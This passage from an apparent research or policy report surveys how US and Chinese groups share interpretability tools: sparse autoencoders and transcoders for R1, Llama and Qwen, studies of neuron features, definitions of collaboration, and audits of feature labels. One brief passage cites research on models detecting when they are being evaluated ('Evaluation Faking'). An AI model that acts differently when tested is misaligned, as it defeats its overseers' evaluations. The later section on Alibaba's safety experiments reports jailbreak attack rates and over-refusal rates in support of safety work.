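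Goodfire trained one SAE on a general set of reasoning problems, which it also published, and the other on a public collection of mathematics. Since few researchers can run R1, the company released databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. People can use these to study the features without running the model, though steering still requires running it.

In Goodfire's steering experiments, R1 tended to begin its chain of thought with a phrase like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Steering from the first word of the response failed, and it worked only when the researchers waited until this phrase was over. They attribute this to the phrase being so common in R1's training that the model treats it as part of the prompt.

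The other oddity appeared when Goodfire steered too hard. Most models fixate on the amplified concept and then become incoherent. With some features, R1 first returned to normal behaviour and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire suggests that the model detects its own confusion and corrects course. If reasoning models generally do this, steering would be a less dependable way to suppress dishonest answers, for example. But this explanation is a guess, and Goodfire had not investigated either effect systematically.

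The release contains only two SAEs, compared with 256 in Llama Scope, but they are for R1 itself. DeepSeek had published no dictionaries for R1, and the Fudan group's Llama Scope R1 covers only one of the small models derived from it.

### Transcoders for Qwen3

American and European researchers have also made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Qwen models. Neuronpedia lists SAEs by David Chanin and Adam Karvonen next to Alibaba's own Qwen-Scope.

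Qwen-Scope lacks transcoders, but outsiders have made a set for the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. These transcoders have about 164,000 features per layer and are on Hugging Face under the account name "mwhanna", which evidently belongs to Michael Hanna, one of circuit-tracer's two authors. With ready-made transcoders, a circuit-tracer user can trace a Chinese model as easily as an American one.

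Mateusz Piotrowski, the other author, has since questioned what transcoders find. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that an MLP already has neurons of its own. Each neuron responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction to the output, which is also how a transcoder feature works. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if it closely matches a single neuron on both sides:

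cos(e, e') > 0.6 and cos(d, d') > 0.6

where e and d are the feature's input and output directions and e' and d' are the neuron's. If most of the active features are copies of neurons, researchers could save themselves the training and read the neurons.

They examined 13 open transcoders, including two from Llama Scope and four from the Qwen3 set. The figures below are for a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

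| Transcoder | Made by | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Google DeepMind | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | "mwhanna" | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | "mwhanna" | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, narrow | Fudan | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wide | Fudan | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a minority of every dictionary, but they account for more than half of what activates at this depth. They are much rarer in early layers. The pattern holds for three model families and three makers, so it is unlikely to come from one group's training code. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the Qwen transcoders weak, so the Qwen numbers deserve less trust.

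Transcoders still did better at picking out narrow concepts, such as particular two-word phrases. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values within each pair. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both transcoders, and about half of those were neuron features.

The Fudan group reported that Llama Scope's wider dictionaries contained new features as well as finer versions of old ones. Going from the narrow to the wide transcoder adds about 98,000 features, but only about 8,000 of them are neuron features. If Llama behaves like Gemma, many of the other 90,000 would be different after another training run. Nobody has shown that for Llama Scope, but the training code and text are public, so anyone with enough computing power can check.

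### Who uses Llama Scope

Llama Scope is easy to use with American software. Its model card, by He and colleagues, links to the list of SAEs that SAELens can load. Neuronpedia's page for one of the dictionaries, *16-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K*, gives its width, training text and loading instructions. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* also offers SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen-Scope suite for that model through SAELens, with 81,920 features per layer.

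Llama Scope contributed to the idea that a model's neurons might serve in place of a trained dictionary. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), at universities in Japan and Abu Dhabi, compared the two in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, using Gemma Scope for Google DeepMind's models and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, a simple classifier used a few features to detect properties such as sentiment. It scored 0.879 with Llama Scope's features and 0.876 with the MLP's own neurons. A model with random weights scored 0.837, so the test isn't very demanding.

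Shabalin and Piotrowski's paper, from Japan and Abu Dhabi, cites this result as one of two that prompted the study. Part of its evidence therefore came from a dictionary built in Shanghai for a Californian model. An American paper then followed up on the study and tested the Fudan group's transcoders again. None of this required the Fudan group's involvement, and the group might not have welcomed the conclusion.

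### Chinese methods in American research

Borrowed methods are harder to trace than borrowed models, because researchers can use a method without loading anyone's files. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* contains a small example in its appendix. Like the Fudan group, Shabalin and Piotrowski start training with many active features and gradually reduce the number, in their case from 256 to 32. They cite the Fudan paper, Llama Scope, only to note that the Fudan group reduced the number linearly, while they followed a curve. The citation shows that they knew the Fudan group had used this technique, but not that they learned it from the paper.

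For another part of the work they used Muon, a rule for updating weights during training, and cited a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues on using it for large language models. That paper came from Moonshot AI, though an American developer created Muon. Muon is unrelated to interpretability. Much of what the two countries share is probably general engineering like this, which appears in interpretability papers because the research required some training.

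Neuronpedia went further when it added the Fudan group's attention graphs, since an American website now runs a Chinese interpretability method for its visitors.

Chinese companies are working on the same problems. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, set out to improve Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder. Anthropic's recipe relies on a sparsity penalty, with the usual trial and error. OpenAI's Top-K rule avoids that, but gives every layer the same number of active features even though the middle layers are harder to approximate. Zhuo and colleagues put the features of all layers into one competition. Feature i at layer l gets the score

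s = z‖w‖

where z is its strength and ‖w‖ is the combined length of everything it writes to that layer and later ones. Only the K highest scores in the whole model survive. This is the Fudan group's ranking rule extended across layers, although Zhuo and colleagues credit Anthropic for it.

They tested the method on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with K = 360. Layer 16 had about 14 active features per token and the last layer had fewer than one. The transcoder left 27.1% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32.2% for a version based on Anthropic's recipe that used 452 features. Most of that gain comes from Top-K, since using 10 features in every layer already brought the figure down to 27.6%. The fixed total also allowed a shortcut that made each training step 2.9 times as fast, which may matter more to a group with limited hardware.

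ByteDance published the finished weights, so American researchers can download a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B instead of training one.

### How uneven the exchange is

In early 2025, China generally supplied the models and the United States the methods. For example, an American company worked out how to look inside DeepSeek's R1. Llama Scope was already an exception, and by late 2026 there are too many exceptions for this generalization to be very useful. Alibaba publishes dictionaries for its own models, the Fudan group has extended circuit tracing to attention, and ByteDance has improved on an Anthropic recipe.

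Neuronpedia now also has SAEs for American models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran most of their detailed experiments on Gemma 3 and used Qwen and Llama to check whether the results held in other models. ByteDance collected its activations by running Qwen on Olmo 3's public training text, because Alibaba keeps Qwen's training text private.

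Sparse dictionaries for language models, attribution graphs and cross-layer transcoders all became established through American laboratories, and the Chinese papers mostly refine them. A refinement can be more useful in practice than the original, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still largely choose the direction of research.

The Top-K rule is as usable now as when OpenAI published it, but models go out of date. The American studies above used Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and in another year researchers will want newer models. They therefore depend on Chinese companies continuing to release them, and Stanford HAI warns that the Chinese government's continued support for these releases is not guaranteed.

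If Chinese model releases stopped, most of this research could continue with other models. Lu and colleagues also studied two American models, and Li and colleagues also studied Gemma and Olmo. Goodfire's work on R1 is the exception, because in early 2025 no American company had released the weights of a comparable reasoning model.

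## When reuse counts as collaboration

The Fudan group didn't have to ask Meta before building Llama Scope, and the researchers who later tested it didn't have to ask the Fudan group. "De facto collaboration" between the two countries is a misleading label for this kind of reuse, because collaborators can make requests of each other. A researcher who downloads a dictionary and finds that the labels are wrong can't expect the people who trained it to fix them, and a company that releases models hasn't promised the laboratories studying them that it will release more.

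### What collaboration requires

Katz and Martin, in *What is Research Collaboration?* (1997), defined collaboration as researchers working together towards the common goal of producing new scientific knowledge. Laudel added in 2002 that the participants coordinate their activities, and that the goal fits each participant's own goals or interests. The participants can have different motives. For example, a university group that wants citations and website operators who want visitors may both want the same dictionary to be easy to use.

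"Working together" is harder to define. Katz and Martin described a strong sense, in which collaborators are only those who contribute directly to all the main research tasks, and a weak sense, which includes anyone who provides any input. The strong sense excludes most members of a large team, while the weak sense makes Meta a collaborator on Llama Scope, along with Makhzani and Frey, whose 2013 idea the Top-K rule is based on.

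A definition between the two is more useful. Collaboration is work in which the parties know of each other and adjust what they do to a shared aim. Four tests help in applying it:

- mutual knowledge: each party knows that the other is involved, so it isn't enough for a user to know who made a file;
- a shared aim: both want the same result from this piece of work, whatever their reasons;
- adjustment: each party changes something because of what the other needs or plans to do;
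- return of benefit: both parties get something out of it.

People can collaborate without each of them benefiting. A senior researcher who spends a month helping a student is collaborating even if she gains nothing. But people tend to stop doing things that bring them no benefit, so asking whether each side benefits helps predict whether an arrangement will last.

Reuse can fall short of collaboration in several ways. In diffusion, files and methods spread to people who have no arrangement with their maker. In an exchange, both sides gain from each other's work but plan none of it together. In parallel work, two groups pursue the same aim separately. *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of Chinese AI safety work from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes the Chinese papers as near one-to-one counterparts of Western ones. For example, it pairs *Evaluation Faking*, a Chinese paper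 from 2025, with Anthropic's research on models that can detect when someone is testing them. Such papers can be valuable as independent checks, especially if the groups did not coordinate.

### Five hard cases

| Case | Mutual knowledge | Shared aim | Adjustment | Return of benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company team downloads SAEs from a rival country and publishes a paper | User only | Not necessarily | User only | Perhaps a citation | Diffusion |
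| A maintainer merges code from a developer abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Collaboration |
| A feature browser's operators host a foreign suite after writing to its makers | Yes | Yes | Depends on what they wrote | Yes | Borderline |
| Authors in both countries sign one paper | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually collaboration |
| Two groups improve each other's method only through citations | Yes | Roughly | To finished work only | Yes | Exchange |

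Merging code means accepting someone's change into the official version of a library. The maintainer normally reads the change and asks for corrections, and the contributor makes them. They may know each other only by username and finish in an afternoon, but their exchange meets every test for collaboration. A fork, such as the Fudan group's copy of TransformerLens, requires no such exchange. If the group sent an improvement back and a maintainer accepted it, the two would be collaborating on that improvement, but the rest of the group's use would still be diffusion.

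Hosting is harder to classify. Scholars who study science often treat providing equipment or services as a routine form of collaboration. But an astronomer might visit a foreign observatory, take measurements for a few nights and go home to analyse them. Wray suggested in 2002 that such research is collective but not collaborative, since the lead researcher has all the credit and responsibility. Putting a finished dictionary on Neuronpedia is similar if the site's operators ask permission and the dictionary's makers agree. The Fudan group's attention graphs are a better candidate for collaboration, because somebody had to fit the results to the site's display, and the group and the operators collaborated if they did that together.

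A jointly authored paper usually counts as collaboration. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is itself an example. Four of its five authors have posts at American institutions, and the fifth, Tianshu Sun, works at a business school in Beijing. Sun supervised the project and edited the paper with James Evans of the University of Chicago.

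A paper's byline can mislead about who collaborated, though. Katz and Martin point out that international collaboration doesn't require individuals to collaborate. For example, one researcher with posts in Shanghai and California can produce an "international" paper alone. Conversely, Ponomariov and Boardman surveyed American academics for *What is co-authorship?* and found that the academics' closest collaborators included people they had never written a paper with.

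Whether two groups that only cite each other are collaborating depends on what counts as adjustment. The Fudan group changed its research in response to Anthropic's papers, but Anthropic had already finished that work, and neither group needed to tell the other what it would do next. The two groups published similar ways of explaining attention patterns less than a year apart. Collaborators would probably have discussed their plans beforehand, and one group might then have worked on something else.

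### Counting joint papers

Co-authorship is the usual measure of collaboration because it is easy to count in databases. Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which used data from Georgetown University.

Growth in joint papers had slowed by the early 2020s. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a Stanford report in which the annual number of joint papers grew about fourfold between 2010 and 2021, but by only 2.1% in 2021. The same study links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers from 2020 to 2024 to less collaboration between China and the United States. It attributes the decline to political tension, which is plausible, but a fall in joint papers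 isn't enough to establish the cause.

The trend also depends on whose papers are in the denominator. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 papers from 1990 to 2021, at 41 conferences and in 139 journals. American researchers became more likely to write with Chinese ones, while Chinese researchers became slightly less likely to write with Americans after 2017. Both rates describe the same joint papers:

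r(US) = J / N(US) and r(China) = J / N(China)

J is the number of joint papers, and N is each country's total number of papers. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 papers, of which 100 are joint, so both rates are 10%. If joint papers then rise to 150, American papers to 1,200 and Chinese papers to 2,000, the American rate rises to 12.5% and the Chinese rate falls to 7.5%, although joint work has grown by half. A falling Chinese rate may therefore mean only that Chinese research is growing quickly. The data end before October 2022, when the United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips.

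None of these counts covers interpretability alone. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 3 publications for "mechanistic interpretability" in the Web of Science database in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. With so few publications, a few joint papers would change the collaboration rate a great deal. The database also leaves out much of the important work, since Anthropic publishes many of its interpretability papers on its own website.

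The total number of AI safety papers doesn't show how much interpretability research is being done, because a rise could come almost entirely from other topics. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Chinese safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, based on a database from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field. But Concordia AI found in its own review of such papers that research on interpreting the most advanced models seemed more limited than work in other directions.

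### Counting the use of models

Co-authorship data don't capture reuse, so Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for mentions of five model families: Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. They assigned each paper to the country with the most authors. Researchers in the United States and China mentioned Chinese models at similar rates. Companies, which they counted separately, slightly preferred models from their own country.

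This is the best evidence that the borrowing described in earlier sections is part of something wider. However, the count misses researchers who run their experiments on Qwen but name it only in the body of the paper, and it includes those who mention Qwen in the abstract to criticise it. Naming a model is also partly a choice. Jin and colleagues found almost no mention of Qwen or DeepSeek in American patents, although the same patents often name Llama and ChatGPT. They suspect that lawyers and company rules discourage disclosure, so the patents probably understate how much American companies use Chinese models.

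*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models took the lead in downloads in summer 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models. The report also counted derivatives, which are models made by training an existing model further. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

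A download in these figures is any request for a model's files, including requests from automated tests. About three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Downloads can also understate use, since a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines counts once. Derivatives are better evidence of use because somebody had to do some training to make them. However, a derivative counts only if the uploader fills in a tag naming the original model, so derivative counts are an unreliable guide to who is training SAEs.

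Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal records and got different results. They covered 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators, and counted at most one download per user per day. For models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. Another 57.6% of downloads went to models from unaffiliated individuals or from online communities with no single country. Many of these people repackage a company's model so that it runs on ordinary computers. Longpre and colleagues' alternative method credits such downloads to the company that made the original.

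Both studies record where a model came from but not who downloaded it, so neither measures exchange between the United States and China. A download of Qwen counts the same toward the Chinese total whether it comes from a student in Hangzhou or one in Chicago.

Jin and colleagues tried to locate users through forks, or copies of code, on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They found that developers in the two countries forked the code for open models at similar rates just after release, and that growth levelled off earlier in the United States. But they inferred each developer's country from the time of day, counting forks in the hours up to and including 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If these hours are in universal time, which GitHub's public records use, someone in New York who makes a fork at ten in the morning counts as a Chinese developer, as does nearly everyone in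 Europe during working hours. Growth may have levelled off earlier in the United States, but this method can't establish that.

Contributor records would be the closest measure of collaboration, because a merged change is evidence of adjustment. Every library keeps a log of who changed what, and the discussion of each change is usually public. None of the studies above counts contributors to TransformerLens, nnsight or SAELens by country. The logs give a name and an email address, but not necessarily an employer or a location. A count would also miss advice people gave in private messages, and would include people who only corrected a spelling mistake.

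### Assigning work to a country

The country assigned to Google DeepMind's work depends on the classification rule. Lambert and Brand classify models by the headquarters of the organisation that released them, so Gemma is American, though they acknowledge that this is an imperfect proxy. Jin and colleagues use one rule for papers in general and another for company papers. A paper about Gemma by authors with London addresses falls under "other" in their general count, but under the United States in their company count because the parent company is American. If a Chinese group worked with Google DeepMind's London staff, their paper would therefore count as collaboration between China and the United States under the company rule but not under the general one.

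The program circuit-tracer is hard to assign to one country because Michael Hanna, one of its authors, has a Dutch employer and its sponsor is American. Independent developers are even harder to place, since a volunteer who fixes a bug at the weekend may have no institution relevant to the work.

Many Chinese researchers work at American universities and companies. American institutions rely heavily on talent from China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics*. AI World counted authors by institution for papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and ranked Tsinghua University in Beijing first and Google second. This method includes a Chinese citizen at Google in the American total.

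Counting by nationality would be worse here, because an American and a Chinese student who share an office in Chicago would count as an international collaboration even though nothing had crossed a border. But counting by institution hides how ideas travel. Newman found in 2001 that scientists were more likely to write a paper together if they already had a collaborator in common. A graduate who moves from Shanghai to Chicago and stays in touch with her former supervisor creates such a link between two laboratories. If researchers in the two laboratories warn each other about a bug or a dead end, they are adjusting to each other in a way that no count will show.

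### Is "de facto collaboration" the right name?

The argument for calling reuse collaboration is that open release divides labour between organisations. Llama Scope's model, dictionaries, labels and website came from four different organisations, and a joint project with a budget and a committee might have divided the work in much the same way. People who publish files also accommodate users they have never met by writing loading instructions, choosing permissive licences and using formats that common libraries can read. A shared format can replace a lot of correspondence. On this view, the lack of meetings is not enough reason to say that the organisations aren't collaborating.

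That argument explains why reuse is so productive, but it doesn't show that anyone is collaborating. Writing instructions for any user is different from changing plans for a particular partner. Without partners, nobody divides up the work. Alibaba, ByteDance and Hanna have each trained dictionaries for Qwen3-8B. The three sets differ in kind and may all be useful, but partners in a joint project would at least have discussed whether one model needed all three. The makers also can't choose their users. Meta did not select the Fudan group, and neither owes the other anything, whereas an agreement reached in official talks would commit both sides to something.

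The word "collaboration" also implies approval. Katz and Martin called the benefits of collaboration undoubted, and for that reason asked policymakers to weigh them more evenly against the costs. If every download counts as collaboration, a ban on downloads sounds like an attack on scientific partnership, and a company that copies a rival's published method sounds like the rival's partner.

"De facto collaboration" is therefore a fair name for merged code, and for hosting if the operators and makers worked out the details together, because in both cases people cooperate without a formal agreement. The term is too strong for Goodfire's training of SAEs on R1, Lu and colleagues' steering of Qwen, or the Fudan group's work on Llama, which are all cases of diffusion. The Fudan group's dealings with Anthropic's methods are at most an exchange, and it is hard to see what Anthropic took from it,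 since Fudan did most of the known borrowing. The relationship would become collaboration if, for example, an American user asked for dictionaries at a particular layer and the Fudan group trained them, or if the two groups agreed in advance which models each would cover.

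## The benefits of sharing

Shared tools can be valuable even when the groups using them don't collaborate. A group that downloads a suite of trained tools doesn't have to train its own, and researchers who have the same tools can test each other's findings on other models. Both benefits are supported by good evidence. Sharing may also help developers make their models safer, but the evidence for that is thin, and much of it comes from a company testing its own tools.

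### What a download saves

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) gives an unusually clear account of the resources needed to build a suite of SAEs. The project used more than 20% of the computing power that OpenAI needed to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill more than a thousand 20-terabyte drives. It produced over 2,000 SAEs, counting versions that differ only in sparsity.

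Suppose ten groups each want a suite like this. If n is the number of groups and C is the cost of training one suite, the total is nC when every group trains its own. If one group trains the suite and the others download it, the total is about C, so the saving is

S = (n − 1)C

With n = 10 and C at 20% of GPT-3's training, the groups save 1.8 times the computing power that went into GPT-3.

That is an upper limit, because most of the ten groups would have trained only one SAE for one layer, which takes far less compute than a whole suite. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips can process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds when training an SAE with 131,000 features. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. The group would also have to run Gemma to produce the activations, and storing them takes about 100 tebibytes for one position in one layer of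 the 9-billion-parameter model. A well-funded university laboratory could probably manage that. Downloading the suite helps most with questions that involve every layer.

Most of the saving from sharing tools doesn't depend on exchange between the United States and China. If five of the ten groups are American and five are Chinese, and they share only within their own country, they need two suites instead of one. Sharing across the border then saves the cost of one suite, which is a ninth of the total saving. This assumes that each country has somebody willing to pay for a suite for every model worth studying.

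Some researchers could not have paid to train their own SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues blame the high cost of training for limiting research outside industry, although the Fudan group produced Llama Scope at a university. Using a finished suite costs much less. *HalluSAE* (2026), a method for detecting false statements that a model makes up, uses Gemma Scope's SAEs for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. It runs on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, a type sold for gaming computers, and loads the SAEs one layer at a time. Vafaii and colleagues trained some comparison SAEs on about 50 million tokens at a single layer, and used Gemma Scope's much more heavily trained SAEs as a stronger reference.

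These savings don't last, because researchers move on to newer models. Sixteen months after Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind released a suite for Gemma 3, covering five model sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that this required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as before, and training over a trillion parameters.

Openly released dictionaries let researchers study models without the expense of training their own. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), by a single author at Columbia University in New York, needed dictionaries for every layer of three Gemma 3 models and of Llama-3.1-8B. Karne downloaded all of them, the Gemma dictionaries from Google DeepMind and the Llama dictionaries from Fudan. He paid six native speakers $125 to $200 each, about $1,000 in total, to check his test sentences.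 Training the dictionaries would have cost far more.

### Why a second model family helps

A finding on one model may be a quirk of that model, caused by its training text, its architecture or the way it splits words into tokens. The dictionary can also produce false patterns. A test on Gemma, Llama and Qwen changes all of these at once.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Let p be the chance that a general fact about language models shows up in a test on one model, and q the chance that the same result appears when there is no such general fact. After n successful tests on different models,

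odds after = odds before × (p/q)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that a test succeeds with probability 0.9 if a finding is general and 0.3 if it isn't. One success then multiplies the odds that the finding is general by 3, and three successes multiply them by 27 if the tests fail independently. In practice they don't, because model developers use similar architectures and much of the same web text. If all three tests also use dictionaries trained with the same program, a fault in that program could produce the same false result three times. Replication is therefore most convincing when the dictionaries also come from different makers.

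Shabalin and Piotrowski had this advantage when they compared transcoders with plain neurons. They used 113 classification tasks to test how well a few features could detect a property of a text. They tried eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and the neurons did as well or better every time.

Transcoders were much better than neurons at detecting two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases tested, the passage that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase at the point of strongest activation. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. Researchers who want to detect something that specific still have a reason to download a transcoder.

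### An audit of feature labels

Karne used the same approach to test the labels that a language model writes for features. Most users of a feature browser rely on these labels, so they will expect a feature labeled "political leaders" to respond to political leaders in any language.

Serbian is useful for testing this because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added a reworded version and an unrelated sentence for each. This gave him 3,600 texts. He ran them through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features were active at the last token. He measured the overlap between two texts as

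J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are their sets of active features. J is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two Serbian forms of a sentence had an average overlap of 0.73. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation had 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore do seem to follow meaning across languages.

Karne then looked up the Neuronpedia labels for the four layers that had them. He kept features that were active for both an English sentence and its reworded Russian translation, and whose labels described content rather than spelling or grammar. If a feature's label is right, the feature should also be active for other versions of the sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which it was not active.

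| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, and missed Serbian in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as in Latin script. The comparison with English somewhat exaggerates the problem because Karne selected features that already worked in English and Russian. The comparison between scripts avoids this because the words are the same and he used neither form to select the features.

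The misses were of different kinds, however. Karne checked 60 of them by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the passages that activated the feature most strongly, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept even in part. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" responded to the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. It did not respond to the Serbian Cyrillic version, which was correct if the label is accurate. In cases like this, the label is wrong for the English sentence too. The test also measured responses only at the last token, so a feature that responded earlier in the Serbian sentence counted as a miss.

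Karne repeated the overlap measurements on Llama with the Fudan group's dictionaries. The overlap between the Serbian forms was lower, at 0.48, but the general pattern was the same. He repeated the label test only on smaller Gemma models, so nobody has shown that Llama Scope's labels fail in the same way.

The misses roughly follow how common each kind of text is online. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. A label written from mostly English passages is best read as a description of how the feature behaves in English. An American who uses such labels to search a Qwen model for deception may miss how the feature behaves in Chinese. Karne didn't test Chinese, which is much more common online than Serbian, so the gap may be smaller for Chinese. He suggests giving the labeller passages in several languages, which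 should be easy for a site with users in both countries.

### When simpler methods do better

A free dictionary saves little if a cheaper tool does the same job. The usual competitor is a linear probe, a classifier that computes

s = w · x + b

from the activation x and predicts that a property is present if s is above zero. A researcher can train w and b from labelled examples on an ordinary computer, without any dictionary.

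*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) reviews several studies which found that SAEs didn't beat this. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE features when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and when the test data differed from the training data, and found no consistent gain. Smith and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of text. AxBench, Stanford's steering benchmark, had similar results.

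Mallagundla and Patel also cite more favourable studies, including one by Gallifant and colleagues, which found that SAE features did better than raw activations at safety classification. In their own experiment, Mallagundla and Patel trained small networks to label the topic of each word as Gemma 3 wrote it, using either Gemma Scope 2's features or the raw activations. The raw activations worked equally well, but the networks using them had to be several times larger.

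SAEs are probably a poor choice for someone who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. They make more sense for finding something nobody thought to look for, but that use is harder to test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, even as the team released the largest suite so far. In the technical report, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) ask other researchers to find tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines.

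Open release made much of this criticism possible, since anyone who doubts a dictionary can load it and compare it with a probe. Researchers share tests as well as dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, and Vafaii and colleagues report results on what appear to be the same 113 tasks.

### How errors and corrections spread

Common tools also spread mistakes. If a popular suite has a gap, every study that uses it has the same gap, so agreement between those studies is weaker evidence than it seems. A wrong label on Neuronpedia can mislead people in both Shanghai and Boston.

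Corrections can spread just as far. Researchers found flaws in the first Gemma Scope, and Google DeepMind trained the second with a technique called Matryoshka, after the nested Russian dolls. The technique requires the first few thousand features to give a usable reconstruction by themselves, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. This discourages the SAE from breaking a broad concept into fragments. Google DeepMind announced that the technique resolves certain flaws, but McDougall and colleagues list its effect on feature splitting as an open problem.

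A correction doesn't fix the files people already have. Gemma Scope 2 covers only Gemma 3, so anyone still working on Gemma 2, as in *HalluSAE*, has to use the older dictionaries or train new ones. A website can replace a bad label for everyone at once, but someone repeating an earlier study might then test different labels without knowing it. Neuronpedia's labels can change and have no version numbers, so Karne had to publish copies of the ones he tested in his audit.

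### Alibaba's safety experiments

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples of such requests with suitable answers. The examples inevitably leave gaps. In *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's Qwen Team used SAE features to find and fill these gaps.

The team began with WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, some of them disguised to trick a model. It ran a sample through Qwen3-8B and listed the features in layer 30 that seemed relevant to safety, giving priority to those that no example activated. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote new prompts from the features' descriptions, and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the answers. The team kept a prompt only if it activated the intended feature. It measured coverage as

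coverage = target features activated by at least one example / all target features

The guided examples covered 99.74% of the targets. The same number of safety examples written without this guidance left a substantial part uncovered.

The method selected for high coverage, so the more important test was whether the trained model behaved better. The team trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples plus various safety examples.

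| Safety examples | Accuracy | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 natural | 71.75% | 22.0% | 34.5% |
| 4,000 natural, 4,000 unguided synthetic | 72.00% | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| 4,000 natural, 4,000 feature-guided synthetic | 77.75% | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| 120,000 natural | 78.75% | 21.0% | 21.5% |

With 8,000 safety examples, the guided data came within a point of the result for 120,000 natural ones. That would save a developer a lot of data collection. But the accuracy figures are consistent with

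accuracy = 100% − (successful attacks + harmless requests refused) / 2

which means that a model can score higher without resisting attacks any better. The guided data did exactly that. Compared with the unguided data, refusals of harmless requests fell by 15.5 points, while successful attacks rose by 4. A model that refuses fewer harmless requests is more useful, and people may be less tempted to switch its safeguards off. It isn't safer in the sense that most readers would expect from a "safety accuracy" score.

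The Qwen Team's other safety experiment used features to detect toxic text. For each feature f it calculated

Δ(f) = P(f is active | toxic) − P(f is active | clean)

and chose up to ten features with the largest differences. Its classifier calls a text toxic if any of the chosen features is active anywhere in it. In English this gave an F1 score above 0.90 for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of toxic texts caught, and 1 is perfect.) A tenth of the labelled examples was enough for about 99% of the performance.

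Each alarm can be traced to a particular feature and word, which helps a person reviewing the decision. But the Qwen Team reports no comparison with a linear probe trained on the same examples, a method that has outperformed SAEs elsewhere. Features chosen in English also worked much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic than in Russian or French. This fits Karne's results, and the weak performance in Chinese is notable for a model from a Chinese company. Features chosen from Chinese examples may well do better on Chinese text.

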